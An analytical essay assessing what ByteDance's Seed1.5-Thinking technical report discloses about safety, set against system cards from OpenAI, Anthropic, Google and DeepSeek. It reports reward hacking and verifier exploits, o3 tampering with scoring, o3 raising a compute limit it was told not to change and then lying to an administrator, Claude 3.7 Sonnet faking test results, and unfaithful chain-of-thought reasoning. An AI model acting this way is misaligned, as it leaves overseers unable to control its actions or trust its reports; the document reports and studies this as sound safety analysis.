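# ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking Report and What It Discloses About Safety

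## The model, the report and the documents it is judged against

Seed1.5-Thinking is a large language model that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released in April 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long series of intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before it answers. This helps most in mathematics, programming and science. Its developers also published a technical report that explains the training in detail and gives the model's scores, but contains very little about risk. How much that matters depends partly on who wrote the report, how capable the model was, and whether ByteDance had another place to address risk.

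### Organisations, names and dates

ByteDance's Seed research team built the model and wrote the report. Volcano Engine, which some English-language outlets call Volcengine, is ByteDance's cloud company and sells access to the model. Doubao is the brand name for both ByteDance's chatbot and the commercial models behind it. The research team and the people who deal with customers therefore work in different parts of the group. It was Volcano Engine that signed a Chinese industry pledge on AI safety in December 2024.

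Seed has been a separate unit since its founding, and its head reports directly to ByteDance's top management, according to 邓 and 张 (2026). Their article, *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*, covers the first talk in which a Seed manager publicly explained the team's technical thinking. Seed set up a department for model safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 in *豆包死磕“10万亿”* (2026). ByteDance staff may well have worked on safety before then, since a new department often brings together people who already do the job.

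By the end of March 2025, ByteDance's Doubao models were processing more than 12.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, according to a broker's note that Zhitong Finance summarised in *Jianghai Securities* (2025). In October 2025, Caixin's *ByteDance Pulls Ahead in China’s AI Cloud Race* (2025) put the company's share of China's public cloud market for language models at nearly half.

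The technical report, *Seed-Thinking-v1.5* (2025) by Chen, Fan, Liu and colleagues, is dated 10 April 2025. Four days later the team announced it on its website, in ByteDance Seed's *ByteDance's Latest Thinking Model, Seed-Thinking-v1.5 Technical Details Disclosed* (2025), and promised developers access to the model from 17 April through Volcano Engine's API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. On that day Volcano Engine launched the Doubao 1.5 Deep Thinking Model. The broker's note in Zhitong Finance gives it the same size and reward system as the model in the paper, so it is evidently the same model under its commercial name.

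Seed later changed the research name as well, from Seed-Thinking-v1.5 to Seed1.5-Thinking. The company tends to give its models separate research and product names. ByteDance Seed's *First Release of Seed VLM Tech Report* (2025) shows that a sister model that handles images was called Seed1.5-VL in the research literature and Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro on Volcano Engine. Anyone searching for safety material on the April model has to try at least three names. According to the broker's note, the Doubao app used a version with extra training that let it search the web while reasoning, so the public used a somewhat different system from the one in the paper.

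ByteDance has since replaced the model with a series of successors: Doubao 1.6, Doubao 1.8 in December 2025 (Pandaily, *Volcano Engine Releases Doubao Large Model 1.8*, 2025), Seed2.0 in February 2026 and the current generation, Seed2.1, on 23 June 2026 (ByteDance Seed, *Seed2.1 Officially Released*, 2026). The company upgraded Seed2.1 Pro in September but had not released a planned 2.2 by early December, 钛媒体 reported.

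### The architecture

Seed1.5-Thinking is a mixture-of-experts model. An ordinary ("dense") language model uses all its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Seed1.5-Thinking has 200 billion parameters, of which about 20 billion are active for each token. It therefore needs roughly as much computation per token as a 20-billion-parameter model, although the hardware still has to hold all 200 billion in memory.

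That is small for its class. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model that ByteDance used as its main comparison, has 671 billion parameters. ByteDance Seed said its own model costs half as much to run as R1.

### How Seed trained it

Chen and colleagues describe two stages of training that start from a base model, a network that has already learned from a large body of text. They do not describe how Seed produced the base model.

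The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Seed used 400,000 examples, of which 300,000 were problems with checkable answers. The other 100,000 came from the fine-tuning data of an earlier model, Doubao 1.5 Pro, and covered creative writing, factual questions, safety and calling software functions. The answers had to contain long chains of thought, which few existing texts did, so human experts worked with an internal model to produce a few dozen good examples. Seed trained a provisional reasoning model on these, had it answer many more problems, and used an automatic check to select the good answers. The team applied this procedure mainly to mathematics, then repeated it in other fields. It limited each example to 32,000 tokens and trained on the full set twice.

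The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The result depends on where the scores come from, and Seed used different sources for different kinds of problem.

For problems with a definite answer, the score comes from checking the model's answer. The largest group for which the report gives a number is 100,000 competition-style questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, most of them mathematical. The team removed questions that Doubao 1.5 Pro solved on every attempt, had human experts review reference answers that looked wrong, and rewrote multiple-choice questions so that the model could not benefit from guessing. A verifier, itself a language model, decides whether each new answer is equivalent to the reference answer. Seed built two versions of this verifier,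 the later one partly to make cheating harder. Solutions to programming problems run against unit tests in a closed environment, but the report doesn't give the number of these problems. About 10,000 logic puzzles of 22 kinds, including Sudoku and mazes, come with a program that checks the solution, and the team adjusted their difficulty as the model improved.

Creative writing, translation and role-play have no reference answer, so Seed trained a reward model, a separate model that stands in for human judgement, to score them. It compares two responses and estimates the probability that one is better than the other, which is used as the score. Seed trained it on the human preference judgements used for Doubao 1.5 Pro. For some prompts, both the verifier and the reward model scored the responses.

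Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought is unstable. Chen and colleagues write that two runs could end up as much as ten points apart, and a good part of the paper deals with remedies. One of them shows the level of detail. The standard method limits how far a single update may move the model, and Seed changed the limit:

$$\text{credit for one token} = \min(rA,\ \bar{r}A), \qquad 1 - a \le \bar{r} \le 1 + b$$

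Here $r$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update, and $A$ estimates how much better than expected that token turned out to be. $\bar{r}$ equals $r$ within the band from $1 - a$ to $1 + b$, and equals the nearer edge when $r$ is outside it. Training adjusts the model to increase the average credit over all tokens, and the band removes any benefit from pushing $r$ past its edges. If both margins were 0.2, for example, a token with a probability of 50% could gain credit for rising to 60%, but one with a probability of 1% could gain credit only up to 1.2%, so unusual approaches become more likely only slowly, even when they work. Seed set the upper margin separately and raised it, which gives rare tokens more room to grow and keeps the model trying new approaches.

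### Where the model stood in April 2025

ByteDance's own figures place Seed1.5-Thinking above DeepSeek R1 on most tests of reasoning and below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Test | Seed1.5-Thinking | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 86.7% | 79.8% | 92.0% |
| GPQA diamond (advanced science questions) | 77.3% | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, solved within eight attempts) | 55.0% | 45.0% | 56.3% |
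| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 12.9% | 30.1% | 52.9% |

The mathematics gaps are smaller than they look because AIME, a competition for American school students, has only 30 problems a year. Each problem is worth more than three points, so the gap to Gemini is between one and two problems. The SimpleQA score is the weak spot, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the model's size, arguing that the test measures memory more than reasoning. Their full comparison also includes OpenAI's o3-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Beta. Among the five models, Seed1.5-Thinking came first on two benchmarks, the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

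For tasks without a right answer, the team asked human evaluators to compare Seed1.5-Thinking's whole conversations with R1's, and reported an 8% advantage for Seed1.5-Thinking. An outside study, *LLM Reasoning* by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, offers some support. It compared 36 models on reasoning tasks in Chinese at the University of Hong Kong and ranked "Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking)" first overall. This is probably Seed1.5-Thinking, although the name does not quite match the one from the April launch.

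Seed1.5-Thinking was close to the frontier in April 2025, but not at it, and it is weak by the standards of late 2026. Its disclosure matters today mainly as a record of what a leading Chinese developer chose to publish when the model was new.

### Four places where safety information can appear

A technical report is a developer's account of its engineering, written mostly for other engineers. Developers have no fixed duty to cover safety in it. Some include a safety section, some publish a separate document, and others publish nothing about safety.

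A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests, known risks and safeguards. Shorter versions are often called model cards. Readers can expect to learn what the testers tried, what the model did and what the developer changed as a result, but the label doesn't guarantee that a document includes this information. ByteDance later used the label for *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), which it linked from the model's homepage (ByteDance Seed, *Seed 2.0 Official Launch*, 2026). The abstract covers users' needs and the benchmarks that Seed selected to reflect them, which are the usual subjects of a technical report.

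Filings with a regulator may contain much more, but outsiders rarely see them. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to assess the security of services capable of influencing public opinion, and to file with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists of registered services but not the assessments. ByteDance could therefore have tested a model extensively for the regulator without mentioning it in a research paper. The absence of safety results from a technical report is weak evidence about whether anyone ran the tests, though it is much better evidence about what the public could check.

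The service agreement is the contract between Volcano Engine and its customers. Such agreements typically forbid certain uses and assign responsibility when something goes wrong. Readers can infer from them which harms the company's lawyers had in mind. But they seldom contain measurements, and a ban on asking for malicious code is not evidence of whether the model would write it.

### Why the yardstick matters

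The Seed1.5-Thinking report gives engineers much of the detail they want from a technical report. It describes how ByteDance filtered its data and how fast the model learned, and it includes an experiment that went badly: an extra round of fine-tuning on selected answers before reinforcement learning lowered the AIME score from 58% to 54%. A researcher who wants to train a similar model can learn a lot from it. But it contains almost nothing that a reader would look for in a system card, which is organized around the harm a model might do, because the report is organized around the problem of making the model reason.

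The lenient reading is defensible. Seed did not call its paper a system card, and it makes little sense to fault a research team for leaving out material that belongs in another document, perhaps one that another part of the company should write. Users also reached the model through an API, where Volcano Engine could filter requests and answers. A paper about training could leave out such safeguards without being misleading, because they are outside the model.

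But a developer chooses the type of document it publishes. If that choice determined what it had to disclose, any company could avoid questions about safety by publishing only technical reports. The lenient reading works only if the safety information is published somewhere readers can find it. ByteDance also chose to compare its results with those of OpenAI and Google, which publish system cards or model cards for their leading models. High scores in mathematics make it reasonable to ask whether anyone checked if the model could help someone do serious harm, though the scores do not show that it could. It is also reasonable to expect roughly the kind of answer those competitors give.

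## Reading the report for what it says about risk and limitations

Chen and colleagues make few statements about risk or limitations, and most of those concern the quality of training or the model's test scores. Only two, both in section 4.1, are about harm.

| Section | Statement | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Seed-Verifier judges the answers to science and mathematics problems during training | None |
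| 3.1 | A newer verifier makes reward hacking harder | Accuracy of both verifiers |
| 4.1 | The model is less harmful and hallucinates less after supervised fine-tuning | None |
| 4.1 | The fine-tuning data include safety examples | None for safety |
| 4.2 | The risk of reward hacking is one reason why different kinds of training data interfere with each other | None |
| 6.1 | The model is weak on short factual questions and trails on harder mathematics | Benchmark scores |
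| 8 | Reward models as accurate as the verifiers are a goal for future research | None |
| Appendix A | Seed-Verifier struggles with complex answers | One worked example |

Reward hacking means earning the reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Hallucinating means presenting something false as fact.

Section numbers refer to the text dated 10 April 2025. Seed later revised the abstract to use the model's new name and link to a page where readers can try it. The revised abstract doesn't mention safety.

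### "Reduced harmfulness"

In section 4.1, Chen and colleagues explain why they fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning instead of starting from the base model. They write that the fine-tuned model is easier to read, hallucinates less and shows "reduced harmfulness". They do not say whether or how they measured harmfulness. The base model is also a weak baseline, because it has learned only to continue text, and almost any training on well-behaved answers will make it less likely to go along with a dangerous request.

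Chen and colleagues don't state what share of the 100,000 examples that Seed took from Doubao 1.5 Pro's data concerned safety. It could be 1% or half. They also don't describe what these safety examples teach. In a Chinese company's training data, "safety" may cover political content that the state forbids as well as, say, instructions for making weapons.

The bigger problem is that both statements describe an intermediate model that customers never used. That model then went through reinforcement learning, which can undo what fine-tuning achieved. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) gave models mathematics problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Standard reinforcement learning could reduce the rate at which models declined to answer by more than 80%. Including 10% unanswerable problems in the training data restored much of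 their willingness to decline, with little loss of accuracy. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a similar problem with safety, where training for reasoning can weaken a model's earlier guardrails.

Reinforcement learning can also make models safer. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), rewarding safe reasoning did this for several families of models, and more reliably than supervised fine-tuning. The effect therefore depends heavily on what the reward covers. Chen and colleagues don't list safety among the kinds of open-ended prompts they used for reinforcement learning, but they may well have included safety prompts, since their list is not exhaustive and the prompts came from Doubao 1.5 Pro. The report doesn't test how harmful the released model was, so readers can't tell whether it was more or less harmful than the fine-tuned one.

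### Reward hacking and the two verifiers

Seed was more forthcoming about reward hacking. Section 3.1 describes two verifiers. The earlier one, Seed-Verifier, reads the question, the model's answer and the reference answer, applies principles written by people, and replies yes or no. Seed-Thinking-Verifier writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Seed lists three problems with Seed-Verifier that the newer model reduces: it is easier to exploit, fails on unusual cases, and is inconsistent about equivalent answers in different forms, such as $2^{19}$ and 524288.

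To compare Seed-Verifier with Seed-Thinking-Verifier, the team labelled 456 cases by hand. Seed-Verifier judged 82.7% of them correctly and Seed-Thinking-Verifier 99.3%, or about 79 errors against 3. But the team chose these cases because Seed-Verifier could not handle them consistently, so 82.7% is far below its usual accuracy. On ordinary training examples, the team reports accuracy above 98% for Seed-Verifier and above 99% for Seed-Thinking-Verifier.

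The report doesn't make clear whether Seed-Verifier or Seed-Thinking-Verifier was used to train the released model. Section 2.1 names Seed-Verifier as the verifier that checks answers during training. In section 3.1, Chen and colleagues concede that Seed-Thinking-Verifier uses a lot of computing power, but call its precise results "crucial" for strong reasoning. Perhaps they used "Seed-Verifier" loosely for both, or switched from one to the other partway through. The accuracy figures on training examples come from training statistics, which suggests that both verifiers ran at some point. If Seed-Verifier checked most of the answers, the 99.3% figure describes a safeguard that was mostly not used in training the released model.

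A verifier's accuracy also doesn't fully measure how much harm its mistakes do. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning down. In one experiment they cite, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Accepting wrong answers does much more damage if the model can learn to trigger the error. When another team built a verifier that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

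Chen and colleagues do not break down the 79 errors by type. Inconsistent verdicts on $2^{19}$ and 524288 would be fairly harmless, because they would withhold rewards for correct answers more or less at random. A phrase that reliably made the verifier accept wrong answers would be much worse, even if it hardly affected the accuracy figure.

High accuracy on a fixed set of cases also does not show that a verifier will resist exploitation by a model trained against it. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a small verifier and raised the share of correct answers it recognised on a difficult test set from 49% to 62%. They then used it to train another model, which learned to exploit it. That model's average score on mathematics tests peaked at 55.6%, compared with 57.3% when the training used the verifier without fine-tuning.

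Huang and colleagues also found that verifiers that wrote out their reasoning were easily fooled by empty characters or garbled text, while those that gave a direct verdict held up much better. This is awkward for Seed, which argues that Seed-Thinking-Verifier's written reasoning makes cheating harder. The two claims may be compatible, since Huang and colleagues studied verifiers with at most 7 billion parameters and Seed trained its own by reinforcement learning. But Seed's evidence is accuracy on fixed cases, and Seed does not report how often reward hacking occurred during training with either of its verifiers.

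Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more candid in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper the report cites. They describe reward hacking in ByteDance's own training runs. All eight authors' names also appear in Seed1.5-Thinking's contributor list. In their first run, test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined, as the model learned patterns of wording that raised its reward without improving its answers.

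The team had added five million new prompts to that run. Its reward model, which compared each answer with a reference, rated the model's answer better for about 90% of them. People who read the high-scoring answers found that many were worse than the references, and the highest-scoring answers showed the worst reward hacking. The team responded by training on the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts. Shen and colleagues found reward hacking and the loss of variety in answers "stubbornly resistant to complete resolution".

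Shen and colleagues dated their paper 3 April 2025. Eleven days later, ByteDance Seed announced Seed1.5-Thinking and claimed that its upgraded verifier would "eliminate" what it called reward deception. The claim applied to problems with checkable answers, where Shen and colleagues had also found verifiers the most resistant to hacking. It still goes further than the report, which says only that hacking becomes more difficult.

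This information is mainly about training quality. A verifier that accepts wrong answers produces a model that is worse at mathematics, which engineers would want to know even if they didn't care about safety. It also matters for safety, because when reward hacking occurs, the score rises but the model isn't doing what its developers intended. Any rule about harmful content that training enforces through a score can fail in the same way. Such rules would usually depend on a reward model, since most harmful requests have no reference answer. In section 8, Chen and colleagues name general reward models with "comparable accuracy as verifier" as a direction for research, which implies that they did not yet have such models.

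### Weaknesses in the scores

Section 6.1 is the closest the report comes to discussing limitations. Chen and colleagues attribute the model's 12.9% score on SimpleQA to its size. This is plausible because R1, which scored 30.1%, has more than three times as many parameters, and o3-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, scored only 13.8%.

A model's size explains why it doesn't know an answer, but not whether it then guesses or declines to answer. SimpleQA counts wrong answers and declined questions separately, and the difference matters a lot to users. A model that declines to answer most of the remaining 87% of questions is limited, but one that invents an answer each time is unreliable. Chen and colleagues report only the share of correct answers. The other two figures would have shown whether the reduction in hallucinations they claim in section 4.1 survived reinforcement learning.

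Seed also acknowledges that its model trails OpenAI's on harder mathematics. On AIME 2025 it scored 74.0%, against 86.5% for o3-mini. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 new problems that Seed wrote to be harder, it scored 48.0%, against 63.6% for o3-mini. Seed deserves some credit for publishing a benchmark on which two competitors' models, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat its own. The discussion doesn't mention that R1 did slightly better on the programming test Aider Polyglot, with 56.9% to 54.2%, though the reported scores show it.

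### The 8% advantage over R1

Chen and colleagues describe the result of their human evaluation against R1 in three ways. In the abstract, Seed1.5-Thinking beats R1 "by 8% in win rate". In the introduction, they describe the 8% as a rise in users' positive feedback. In section 6.2, the model achieves "an overall win ratio of 8.0%".

Evaluators marked each conversation as a win or a loss, so a win ratio of 8% would literally mean that Seed1.5-Thinking lost 92% of the time. The figure most likely means that it won 8 percentage points more conversations than it lost, or 54% to 46%. The introduction's reference to user feedback is harder to defend, because section 6.2 describes a panel of expert evaluators working from a rubric.

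The report also omits the number of conversations. A 54–46 split would need about 600 of them to be statistically significant by the usual standard. More important for a reader interested in risk, Chen and colleagues do not include avoiding harm among the qualities they list for the evaluation, which are coherence, relevance, creativity and fit with human preferences. This was the only test in which people judged the finished model's behaviour.

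### What is missing

The report has no section on limitations. None of its 14 benchmarks tests whether the model refuses harmful requests or how easily it gives in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around such refusals. The report includes no dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. It also describes no red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and no deployment safeguards, such as API filters or monitoring for misuse. The future work it proposes is on more efficient training, harder tasks and better reward models.

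A keyword search can give a different impression because the report mentions red-teaming in Appendix B, which presents samples of the model's creative writing. One prompt asked for a dialogue between an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. In the resulting scene, the fictional Claude talks about releasing red-team datasets, and the fictional GPT-4 lists rate limits and content filters among its safeguards. Seed1.5-Thinking made up these lines, which are about other companies' products.

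Searching for "safety" is no better. The word occurs four times in the dialogue and the reasoning printed with it, and once in the description of the fine-tuning data. Anyone who scores companies' disclosures by counting terms, or by asking a language model to look for them, could credit ByteDance with red-teaming and safeguards based on a fictional dialogue. The same search would miss the figures on the two verifiers, which appear under reward modelling without the word "safety".

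## Comparing the report with system cards and outside tests

In their introduction, Chen and colleagues list OpenAI's o1 series, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 as the leading reasoning models, and they describe Seed1.5-Thinking's science score as close to that of OpenAI's newer o3. Comparing the same companies on safety is fair. Anthropic published a system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. OpenAI's card for o3 and Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro are both dated 16 April, six days after the date on ByteDance's report and a day before Volcano Engine launched Seed1.5-Thinking.

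### Six subjects, four models

The table below gives one finding per subject from OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). Entries marked "May" come from a longer version of the Gemini card that Google published on 9 May under the same title. The last column covers only ByteDance's technical report.

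| Subject | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Seed1.5-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | 92% of answers acceptable on the harder test | 0.6% of answers broke company policy | Violations 3.6 points lower than for Gemini 1.5 Pro | "Reduced harmfulness", no figure |
| Jailbreaks | 97% of answers acceptable on StrongReject, an academic test | Tested, no overall score | Red-teaming described, no score | No test |
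| Hallucination | 33% on PersonQA, a set of questions about people | Knowing fabrication flagged in 0.31% of conversations | Named as a limitation | Less after fine-tuning, no figure |
| Dangerous capabilities | Solved 59% of professional-level hacking challenges | Roughly doubled people's scores for planning a bioweapon | April: no results. May: early-warning threshold reached for cyberattacks | No test |
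| Outside testers | METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, US and UK government institutes | Deloitte, US and UK government institutes | May: mentioned, not named | No red-teaming described |
| Safeguards | A monitor caught 98.7% of unsafe biology conversations | Defences stopped 88% of prompt injections | Filters listed, not measured | None described |

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something the model reads, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user's wishes.

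The figures, such as o3's 92% and Claude's 0.6%, can't be used to rank the models because each company wrote its own prompts and its own rules about what counts as a violation. They are more useful for comparing a model with its predecessor, and on some measures the newer model did worse. On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as the older o1, which scored 16%. On OpenAI's harder test, the share of acceptable answers to requests for threatening hate speech fell from 91% to 82%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke Anthropic's policies three times as often as the previous model (0.6% against 0.2%), while its unnecessary refusals fell from 22.8% to 12.5%. Readers can judge for themselves whether that was a good trade, but Chen and colleagues' claim of "reduced harmfulness" is too vague to assess in the same way.

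ByteDance could also easily have reported how often Seed1.5-Thinking gave a wrong answer on SimpleQA instead of declining, as OpenAI does alongside its models' share of correct answers. OpenAI's small model, o4-mini, answered 20% of the questions correctly and 79% incorrectly, so it almost never declined.

### What the dangerous-capability tests involved

Anthropic's bioweapons trial gave participants 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Participants recruited through an outside company averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, while Anthropic's own staff averaged 27% and 57%. Anthropic had decided that the risk would be acceptable if the model multiplied scores by up to 2.8 and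 significantly higher if it multiplied them by 5. The result was about 2.1. Every plan still contained mistakes that would have caused it to fail. Anthropic released the model with its existing level of safeguards but saw a "substantial probability" that the next one would need stronger protection.

The trial is relevant to ByteDance because Anthropic, a competitor, considered it worth running on a model that scored about as well as Seed1.5-Thinking in advanced science. Google's comparison table lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 78.2% on GPQA diamond, and Seed1.5-Thinking scored 77.3%. GPQA is a poor proxy for the ability to help with a weapon, and Seed1.5-Thinking's weak factual recall might have made it less useful for that purpose. But that is a guess, which a trial like Anthropic's could test.

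OpenAI concluded that o3 stayed below its "High" risk threshold in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, but wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In cybersecurity, o3 solved 59% of the professional-level challenges when given twelve attempts at each, but without help it could not complete either of two simulated attacks on a computer network. In separate tests by Pattern Labs, a security company, o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones.

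The outside testers also found behaviour that a developer might prefer not to publicise. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without supervision, detected reward hacking in about 1% of o3's task attempts. In one task, making code run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, gave o3 a computing budget of 100 credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and then lied about the change to an administrator.

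This evidence is limited. METR had 15 days and worked with earlier versions of the model, and the account in the card is OpenAI's summary. Anthropic names the US and UK institutes as testers but doesn't publish their findings. Still, the results describe how models close to release behave, which ByteDance's discussion of reward hacking does not. Seed didn't report whether the finished model cheats on its users' tasks. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after repeatedly failing a programming task, occasionally wrote code that returned the expected test results without solving the problem. User testing had missed this behaviour, but Anthropic caught it through automated monitoring of the training transcripts and traced it to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

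Anthropic also tested whether a model's written reasoning reliably shows how it reached its answer, which matters for any reasoning model. Researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed Claude's answer. Claude mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 30% of those cases on one set of questions and 19% on another. Reading a model's chain of thought is therefore a weak safeguard on its own.

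### Late and missing cards

The American companies' record that spring was uneven. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported on 9 April, in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a card, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. So on 10 April, the date on ByteDance's report, Google had published no safety results for its leading model either.

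The six-page card came out a week later, about three weeks after the model. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the card "meager" and suspected that Google hadn't finished its tests. Google denied breaking its commitments. In the card, the company says it evaluated the model for dangerous capabilities before release, but it gives no results and promises a separate report "coming soon".

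Google published those results on 9 May, more than six weeks after releasing the model. It found that the March version had reached none of its critical capability levels, the points at which Google considers a model a significant risk without extra protection. But the model had passed the early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, and Google was preparing to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

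Google's figures on disallowed content also provide little information. Google gives only the change from Gemini 1.5 Pro, so readers can't tell whether violations fell from 4% to 0.4% or from 30% to 26.4%. The figures also depend heavily on the test. In the May card, Google repeated the comparison for the same March model with improved tests. The reduction in text violations grew from 3.6 points to 7.0, while the reduction for questions about images shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8.

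OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, another model it released that April. According to Kahn and Nolan, its reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. ByteDance could have made the same argument, since Seed1.5-Thinking trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro on most of the tests that Seed reported. The argument is bad in both cases, because a model's risks depend on what it can do, whether or not a stronger model exists. OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had shown that it could pose certain risks. Kahn and Nolan also describe Meta's card for Llama 4 as about as short as Google's.

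Seed's silence was less unusual in April 2025 than it looks beside the fullest system cards. Anthropic and OpenAI released detailed cards with some of their models at launch, but large American developers sometimes published them late or not at all, as happened with Google and with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

OpenAI has since expanded its system cards. By November 2025, when it released GPT-5.1, it had added mental health and emotional dependence on the chatbot to its standard tests before release. The mental health tests cover conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), for a family of voice models released in July 2026, opens with a numbered list of the main safety points, which helps readers who won't read dozens of pages.

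### DeepSeek's safety report

DeepSeek is a closer comparison, because it is also Chinese and also described its model in a research paper. It released R1 in January 2025. The version of the paper that appeared in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek-AI Team (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, has a long supplement that includes a safety report. The January paper can't have contained the safety report's main comparison, because DeepSeek collected the figures for most of the benchmarks in April, and one of the models it compared, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wasn't released until February.

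The safety report begins with the filter DeepSeek runs around the model on its own service. After each exchange, the system checks the user's question against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven safety standards, which range from weapons and self-harm to compliance with "local policies". The service can then retract the answer. DeepSeek prints the full instructions, so outsiders can see what the filter is meant to block.

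DeepSeek then gives results on six public safety benchmarks, where a higher score is safer. R1 averaged 96.0% with the filter and 89.7% without it. The whole difference comes from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, on which R1 scored 96.3% with the filter and 58.0% without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 83.3% and OpenAI's o1 scored 84.0%, both with whatever filters their developers use. The safety report also covers DeepSeek's in-house tests, other languages and jailbreaks.

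The HarmBench result calls for some caution because DeepSeek ran the test itself, replaced the benchmark's usual judge with a stronger model, and counted every automatic refusal as safe, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. But the 58.0% score is damaging for DeepSeek to publish, particularly because anyone can download R1 and run it without the filter. DeepSeek advises developers who offer R1 as a service to add a similar system.

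ByteDance's Volcano Engine may have run a filter outside the model, and DeepSeek's figures show that such a filter can change results by 38 points. The service could therefore have been safe even if the model alone had tested poorly, so a good result for the service would have revealed little about the model. A useful disclosure would give results for both the model alone and the service, as DeepSeek did for HarmBench.

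DeepSeek's figures also bear on whether training for reasoning can make a model less safe. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 from the same base model, V3 as an ordinary chatbot and R1 as a reasoning model. Without the filter, V3 scored 67.0% on HarmBench, nine points higher than R1. This is only one benchmark and one pair of models, and their training differed in several ways, but it is still a good reason to measure Seed1.5-Thinking's safety after reinforcement learning.

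### Is it fair to compare a training paper with a system card?

The table compares different kinds of document, and OpenAI's card would look just as empty in a table about training as ByteDance's report does in this one. OpenAI describes the sources of o3's training data in general terms, as public information, material from partners, and contributions from users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which scores the company's openness, quotes that passage and gives OpenAI 0 for disclosing how it acquired its data. ByteDance's report is far more specific about the mathematics problems and puzzles used for training, and it deserves credit for that from readers who care about openness in general, and not only about safety.

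The objection shows that the report is not a failed system card, but a training paper can still include safety results. DeepSeek's supplement covers the same kinds of subjects as Seed's report, including training data, reward design and reinforcement learning, and it also contains a safety report. It came out eight months after the model, so it is not a precedent for publishing safety results at launch. But it shows that a Chinese developer could include them in a paper that is still about training.

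The comparison then depends on whether ByteDance published a separate card. The Seed report's abstract links to a Volcano Engine page where readers can try the model, not to a safety document. This makes a card released alongside the report less likely but doesn't rule one out. ByteDance could also have posted a card on a Doubao product page, or published one weeks later, as Google did. If a card exists, the last column of the table describes the wrong document, and the fair criticism is that the report doesn't point readers to the card in the obvious place. If none exists, the objection about genre does little to defend ByteDance, because there is no other document that could contain the missing results.

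### Outside tests

Independent testers could fill some of these gaps without ByteDance's cooperation, since anyone with API access can send a model harmful requests and count the refusals. The University of Hong Kong study ranked a Doubao reasoning model first, but it tested reasoning in Chinese, not safety. DeepSeek's table of safety scores, drawn mostly from Stanford's independent HELM leaderboard, covers models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek itself, but none from ByteDance.

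Two Chinese organisations may have safety results for the model. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, monitors the risks of leading models, and CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, runs its own safety tests. The comparison above doesn't draw on either, so it doesn't rule out outside testing. Volcano Engine served the model as Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, so results may appear under that name.

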